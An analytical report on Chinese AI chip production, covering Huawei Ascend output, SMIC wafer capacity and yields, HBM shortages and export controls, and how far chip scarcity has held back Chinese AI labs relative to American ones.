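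The stock of TSMC dies also makes forecasts for 2025 hard to compare. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, which Patel and colleagues considered far too low. The two estimates would be easier to reconcile if officials were counting only chips with Chinese-made dies. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026, so output from then on is a much better test of SMIC.

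### Memory may run out first

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. The US announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until 31 December, and the plan had leaked months earlier. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that SMIC was no longer the bottleneck and that without more foreign HBM Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026. Their claim that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month can't be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies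 of that size even if every one works. But millions a year is possible, which is enough for their argument.

Huawei has since found a partial way round the HBM shortage. It sells the Ascend 950 in two versions. The 950DT has HBM, while the 950PR probably uses a slower and more plentiful kind of memory. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but Huawei aims it at the first stage of running a language model, when the chip processes the user's prompt. This stage involves more arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory than generating the answer does, so slow memory limits it less.

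With this workaround, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips:

- 750,000 950PRs, which need no HBM;
- 430,000 910Cs, using what remains of the foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026.

At the yields in the table above, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 4,400 wafers a month, allowing for packaging losses. That is less than a quarter of even the lower capacity estimate, so memory seems to limit production before SMIC's wafer supply does, at least for Huawei. But SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its newest process. If N+3 has twice as many defects as the illustration assumes, the same number of chips would take about 11,500 wafers a month. Huawei's latest phone processor also needs N+3 wafers, so in that case SMIC could be the limit.

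Industry reports differ on whether memory or wafers limit production more. The analyst Lin Meibing told 经济观察报 that HBM was the most serious bottleneck, ahead of advanced manufacturing, but also that factories had already allocated nearly all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, stress the shortage of wafers. These accounts can both be right, because Huawei gets wafers first and runs short of memory, while the designers behind it in the queue may not get enough wafers.

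### How the output compares with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips would equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's total would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the upper end of the model's uncertainty range.

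Several of the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stockpiled HBM and gets 75 percent of CXMT's output. It infers smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, an inference it calls highly speculative. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because half of the total was already Huawei's target. The conversion to H100-equivalents also ignores software, so it probably overstates how useful Huawei's chips are.

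The gap between Nvidia and Huawei is narrower in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI compares bandwidth only for the chips that Huawei could build with Chinese HBM. Counting only those chips, Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times Huawei's in arithmetic but 71 times in bandwidth. By 2028 the gaps shrink to about 100 times in arithmetic and 32 times in bandwidth. Bandwidth is often the better measure for chips that serve models to users, so Huawei is less far behind in that work than the headline figure implies, though the gap is still very large.

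McGuire's median forecast was lower, with Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The aggressive case doubled each number, so Epoch AI's 1.5 million for 2026 falls midway between the two. Even in the aggressive case, McGuire put Huawei's computing output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve. McGuire was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Both forecasts also draw on Huawei's published plans, so they aren't fully independent. But even if Huawei made three times as many chips as Epoch AI expects, it would produce less than an eighth of Nvidia's computing output.

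### What the chips cost and who pays

AI chips sell for so much that Huawei can probably bear the extra cost of low yields. In *是时候重估中芯国际了*, an analysis of SMIC's finances, Eastland (2026) calculates that TSMC earned an average of $8,940 per wafer in the first half of 2026. If SMIC charged that for a wafer with 16 good 910B dies, the two dies in a 910C would cost about $1,100, or about $3,400 at three times the wafer price. The memory in a 910C would cost about $1,900 at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers a very low price for smuggled HBM. By comparison, Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT. So low yields hurt Huawei mainly by reducing the number of chips it gets, and subsidies can't easily make up for that while wafers are scarce.

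SMIC's average price is only $2,174 per wafer, but most of its wafers carry older, cheaper chips, so the average is a poor guide to the price of an N+3 wafer. SMIC does not report its AI revenue separately, and it is impossible to tell from its accounts whether the advanced lines make money.

Most of SMIC's costs come early, when it buys machines. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the price of those machines over several years, made up about 42 percent of its cost of sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). Once the machines are in place, an extra wafer is fairly cheap to make. Revenue rose by $184 million from the previous quarter while the cost of sales fell slightly, which lifted the gross margin to 29.9 percent. Healthy sales of ordinary chips therefore help SMIC cover the cost of its advanced lines.

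The state also carries some of the risk, because its main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

### Export controls or a worldwide boom

SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter, up from 93.7 percent in the second. This does not by itself show that export controls are limiting its output of advanced chips, because the figure covers the whole company, and even 45,000 advanced wafers a month would be only about 9 percent of SMIC's total capacity. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, ran at 102.9 percent, though it mostly makes power-management chips, microcontrollers and flash memory, which the controls do not target. Its president, Bai Peng, said it could not meet at least half of its orders. He had already credited AI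 demand for record revenue in the second quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). TSMC also cannot meet demand, although it can buy any machine it wants. Its chairman said in October that demand for advanced chips far exceeded what it could supply.

The boom also slows expansion. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, said in November that popular machines now take 16 to 24 months to arrive, and the scarcest ones longer, because so many chipmakers are expanding at once. SMIC's capital spending fell from $1.84 billion in the second quarter to $1.09 billion in the third. Zhao attributes the fall to late deliveries, while Eastland wonders whether spending has peaked. SMIC has also cut back on engineering and research wafers to fill urgent orders. Foundries normally set aside about 5 percent of capacity for these wafers, which they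 use to improve their processes, so the cutback may slow the yield gains that large AI dies need.

The boom mostly explains why SMIC's factories are full, and the November rule came too late to affect the third-quarter results. The controls explain much more of why China makes so few AI chips, because they keep it from buying EUV scanners, many American tools and foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000, if it had enough HBM for every die. That probably overstates the effect of the controls today. Foreign memory makers have already sold nearly all of their 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation, to Nvidia and cloud companies, so Chinese buyers would have to compete for scarce supply even if the US lifted the ban.

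The Chinese government wants more factories to make advanced chips. Nikkei Asia's sources say that SMIC is copying its Shanghai process at its Beijing plants. They also say that Hua Hong has joined the effort under pressure from central and local governments, with some technical help from Huawei, though this doesn't show that SMIC has licensed its processes to Hua Hong. Several Huawei-linked chipmakers in southern China are preparing to make advanced chips too. All of them need the kinds of tools SMIC was short of, and SMIC's last big expansion relied partly on machines from other Chinese factories. New sites will increase China's total output of advanced chips only to the extent that they use machines that are new to the country or were sitting idle.

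## Whether a shortage of chips has slowed Chinese AI labs

Much of the argument about chips and Chinese AI goes back to January 2025, when DeepSeek, a lab owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a reasoning model called R1. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia soon lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. Many commentators concluded that building good models no longer required large numbers of advanced chips.

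### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

In its technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, DeepSeek said training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the final, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it, so it can't be compared with what American firms spend on developing a model. CSIS points out that DeepSeek was clear about what the figure left out.

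SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost of the final run. The H800s alone could have completed that run in less than 12 days. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, but DeepSeek's fleet would still be large if the true number were half as big.

DeepSeek could buy H800s legally because of a flaw in the October 2022 rules. The rules restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia kept the H100's processing power, slowed its interconnect and sold the result in China as the H800. US officials had expected such a redesign to take years and thought Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a chip from 2017. Former officials told Gregory Allen, who wrote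 the CSIS report, that the government knew by December 2022 that the policy wouldn't work as intended. The government did not ban the H800 until October 2023.

DeepSeek may also have had H100s, which were never legal in China. Some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on them. The analyst Ben Thompson noticed that many of V3's techniques save interconnect bandwidth, which would be an odd priority for a lab with plenty of H100s. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but weak evidence about which chips it used for R1.

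Some people concluded that scarcity had made DeepSeek efficient. The law professor Angela Zhang wrote that by limiting China's access to chips, "the US has inadvertently spurred its innovation". Allen accepts that the limits steered DeepSeek towards methods suited to the H800, but rejects the larger claim. Every leading lab, including those in America, was already trying to get more from its chips, and DeepSeek's gains were in line with a trend that had run for years. High-Flyer had focused heavily on efficient computing before the controls, because fast trading depends on it.

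Allen's argument shows that labs didn't need export controls to pursue efficiency. The controls may still have affected how hard DeepSeek pursued it, but we can't observe how DeepSeek would have behaved with unlimited chips. Allen also argues that DeepSeek would have been more capable with more chips, and that American labs could apply its published methods using far more chips than it had. Nvidia was also selling every chip it could get TSMC to make, so chips withheld from China went to other customers, most of them American.

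DeepSeek's success doesn't support the other conclusion, that the lab had beaten the controls on Chinese chipmaking, because TSMC made the H800s. It was evidence about the rule on finished chips, and Allen attributes much of that success to the rule's first version. In the testimony *DeepSeek*, Allen told a House subcommittee that the lab was not in itself the most significant threat to American leadership, and was more worried that Huawei and SMIC would learn to make AI chips in large numbers.

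### What the labs say about chips

Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1 made the app popular, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thinks it ran short of computing capacity. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less training compute than the leading closed models, and gave more compute as the remedy.

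The most direct statement came from Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet group Tencent, in November 2026, two days after Washington issued its rule on rented compute. He told analysts that the next version of Tencent's Hunyuan model would now take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he said (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Lau didn't say how long the delay would be. Tencent's capital spending had just risen more than sixfold from a year earlier, to $12.2 billion in a quarter, so it was not short of money. The delay comes from the loss of foreign chips, so it is evidence about SMIC only in that Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap.

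Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more optimistic the next day, but mainly about later years. He expects 2027 and 2028 to be the tightest years for computing power in China, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴吴泳铭：2027、2028年将是中国算力最紧缺的两年* (2026). Alibaba will reserve the best chips from its T-Head unit for training, first for its own models and then for those of close partners, and will buy other Chinese chips for some of the work of running models. It would not need to ration chips this way if it had as many as it wanted. Wu also said that the company might lower its long-term target for building computing capacity, according to 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026).

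Wu also said that Alibaba had begun training the next generation of its Qwen models on T-Head chips. Ganglani quotes him as saying that the current chips can already fully support training at the largest scale, but Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that he expects this by the first quarter of 2027, and 东方财富网's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：未来绝大部分模型会完全依赖于国产芯片做训练* (2026) links that date to a new generation of chip. The later date seems more likely, because the Chinese report gives the remark at greater length. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives Wu a reason to praise its products. Starting a training run is also much easier than finishing one.

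### Training a model and running it

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a slow link or a failed chip can hold up the whole run. Running a finished model, known as inference, is less vulnerable to such faults because a company can divide its users' requests among small, independent groups of chips. It can also add more groups as demand grows.

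Chinese chips have done much better at inference than at training. Tom's Hardware reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek researchers had measured the Ascend 910C at about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers there to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

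DeepSeek's failure with Huawei's chips is weak evidence about SMIC, though people often cite it. Huawei was still using its stock of TSMC-made dies, so SMIC may well not have made the chips DeepSeek was struggling with. Software is a more likely cause than manufacturing. Allen writes that customers made little use of the Ascend chips they had already bought because compatible AI software was lacking, and thought that moving all of DeepSeek's work from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would take several years.

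Inference has moved further onto Chinese chips since then. Tao reports that vLLM Ascend, an open-source project for running models on Huawei hardware, lists support for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend configurations. The listing means Ascend can run V4-Pro, but it doesn't show which chips DeepSeek trained it on. Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, said that the company's cloud business mostly runs inference, for which it needs a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But 经济观察报 found in late November that Chinese chips still mostly handle inference and fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model). To catch up with Nvidia's B200 in large-scale training, Chinese companies need more HBM and need to link many more chips into a single system.

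Sheer numbers are less of an obstacle to a single training run than one might expect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of its rating, would need

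10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. That cluster is around a fifth of the capacity that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026 in chips with HBM. Forty percent is probably generous for Ascend, and the calculation assumes that the software and the links between chips work.

So China probably makes enough chips for one lab to train one such model. The shortage matters more for how many labs can do this at once, and for the other work each lab needs chips for, such as serving users and running experiments to decide what to train. Using Chinese chips for inference can indirectly help with training, because it frees Nvidia chips for that harder job.

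### How far behind Chinese models are

Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models comparable to the best American models of the previous summer, a lag of about half a year. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American models that the public can use. The leading American labs also have better models that they have not released, so comparing released models understates the gap.

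A lag of a few months is shorter than one would expect from a large shortage of chips. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that computing resources were growing 4.6-fold a year and that better algorithms multiplied this by three, for combined growth of 13.8-fold a year. If two labs use equally good methods and one has r times as much compute, the lab with less trails by ln(r) / ln(13.8) years. Huawei's forecast output in 2026 is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. A lab with that share of a rival's compute would be about 15 months behind. A lab only six months behind would have more than a quarter of its rival's compute.

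This model is crude because it treats a country's share of chip production as one lab's share of compute, and its growth rates date from early 2025. But the result suggests that Chinese labs have had much more to work with than Huawei's chips. A lag measured in months can also mislead, because under the model's formula the same shortage of compute produces a shorter lag when AI progresses faster. Chinese labs could therefore stay six months behind while their disadvantage in chips grew.

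### What else shapes the gap

Nvidia chips are the most obvious reason that Chinese models have done better than SMIC's output alone would allow. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year after October 2022, though not all of that was for AI chips. Legal imports of downgraded chips continued after that, and smuggling grew once the H800 became illegal. In 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Allen points out that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2 percent by shipping address. Companies often bill and ship to different places for ordinary reasons, so those figures can't be used to estimate how many chips were smuggled.

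Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. By November 2026, according to 经济观察报, large Chinese internet and AI companies had planned or deployed overseas training clusters with a total of nearly 100,000 chips, mostly high-end models like the B200. Each B200 has more than twice the rated computing speed of an H100. If all the clusters were running, they would add more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, close to a quarter of Huawei's expected output for the year.

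Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a lab benefit from computing that a rival paid for. Allen thinks the evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models is quite strong. DeepSeek's early models sometimes introduced themselves as ChatGPT, although a model could also pick up that answer from ChatGPT text on the web. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

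Kaplan thinks better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Ideas spread through papers and published models much more easily than chips cross borders, which helps labs with less hardware. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. A shortage could therefore slow Chinese labs' own discoveries while leaving them free to copy other labs' discoveries. The slowdown might not be visible for years if American labs published their methods, but it would appear sooner if they kept them secret.

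These other influences make it hard to judge Chinese AI by how well or badly SMIC is doing. A strong Chinese model may be good because it was trained on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or on a rival's outputs, and a weak one may be the result of poor software on good SMIC chips. CNBC reported in November that the gap could widen through 2027, as Tao notes, because of both tighter access to Nvidia chips and American efforts to limit distillation. If it does widen, it will be difficult to tell how much each contributed. Xiang Ligang also expects the gap to last, citing the high cost of large training clusters.

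### A cleaner test from 2027

The supply of foreign chips is now shrinking. Washington began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case in January 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company gave no reason and has no current plans to ship more. If each chip sold for $30,000, those sales would equal about 80,000 H200s. The H200 has the same rated computing speed as the H100, so one quarter's imports would have added more than a third as much computing capacity as Huawei produces in an average quarter of 2026.

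Rented compute is also becoming scarcer. The grace period in the November rule ends around mid-February 2027. Some companies have already paused or changed their overseas projects, and a brokerage analyst told 经济观察报 that companies could no longer get new capacity abroad. Huawei's stocks of TSMC dies and foreign HBM should also be nearly gone.

Chinese labs will therefore have to get more of their new capacity from Chinese factories. Wu expects T-Head to supply the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips after 2027. A leading Qwen model trained on those chips would be much better evidence about Chinese chipmaking than anything DeepSeek did with H800s. Long delays at several labs that have working software and money to spend would be evidence that domestic supply is holding them back.

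The test will still be imperfect. Nvidia chips already in China will keep working for years, smugglers may bring in more, and Nvidia could resume sales. Labs can also keep distilling American models. Installing new chips and developing a large model each take months, so models released in early 2027 will mostly reflect the hardware that Chinese labs had before the supply shrank.
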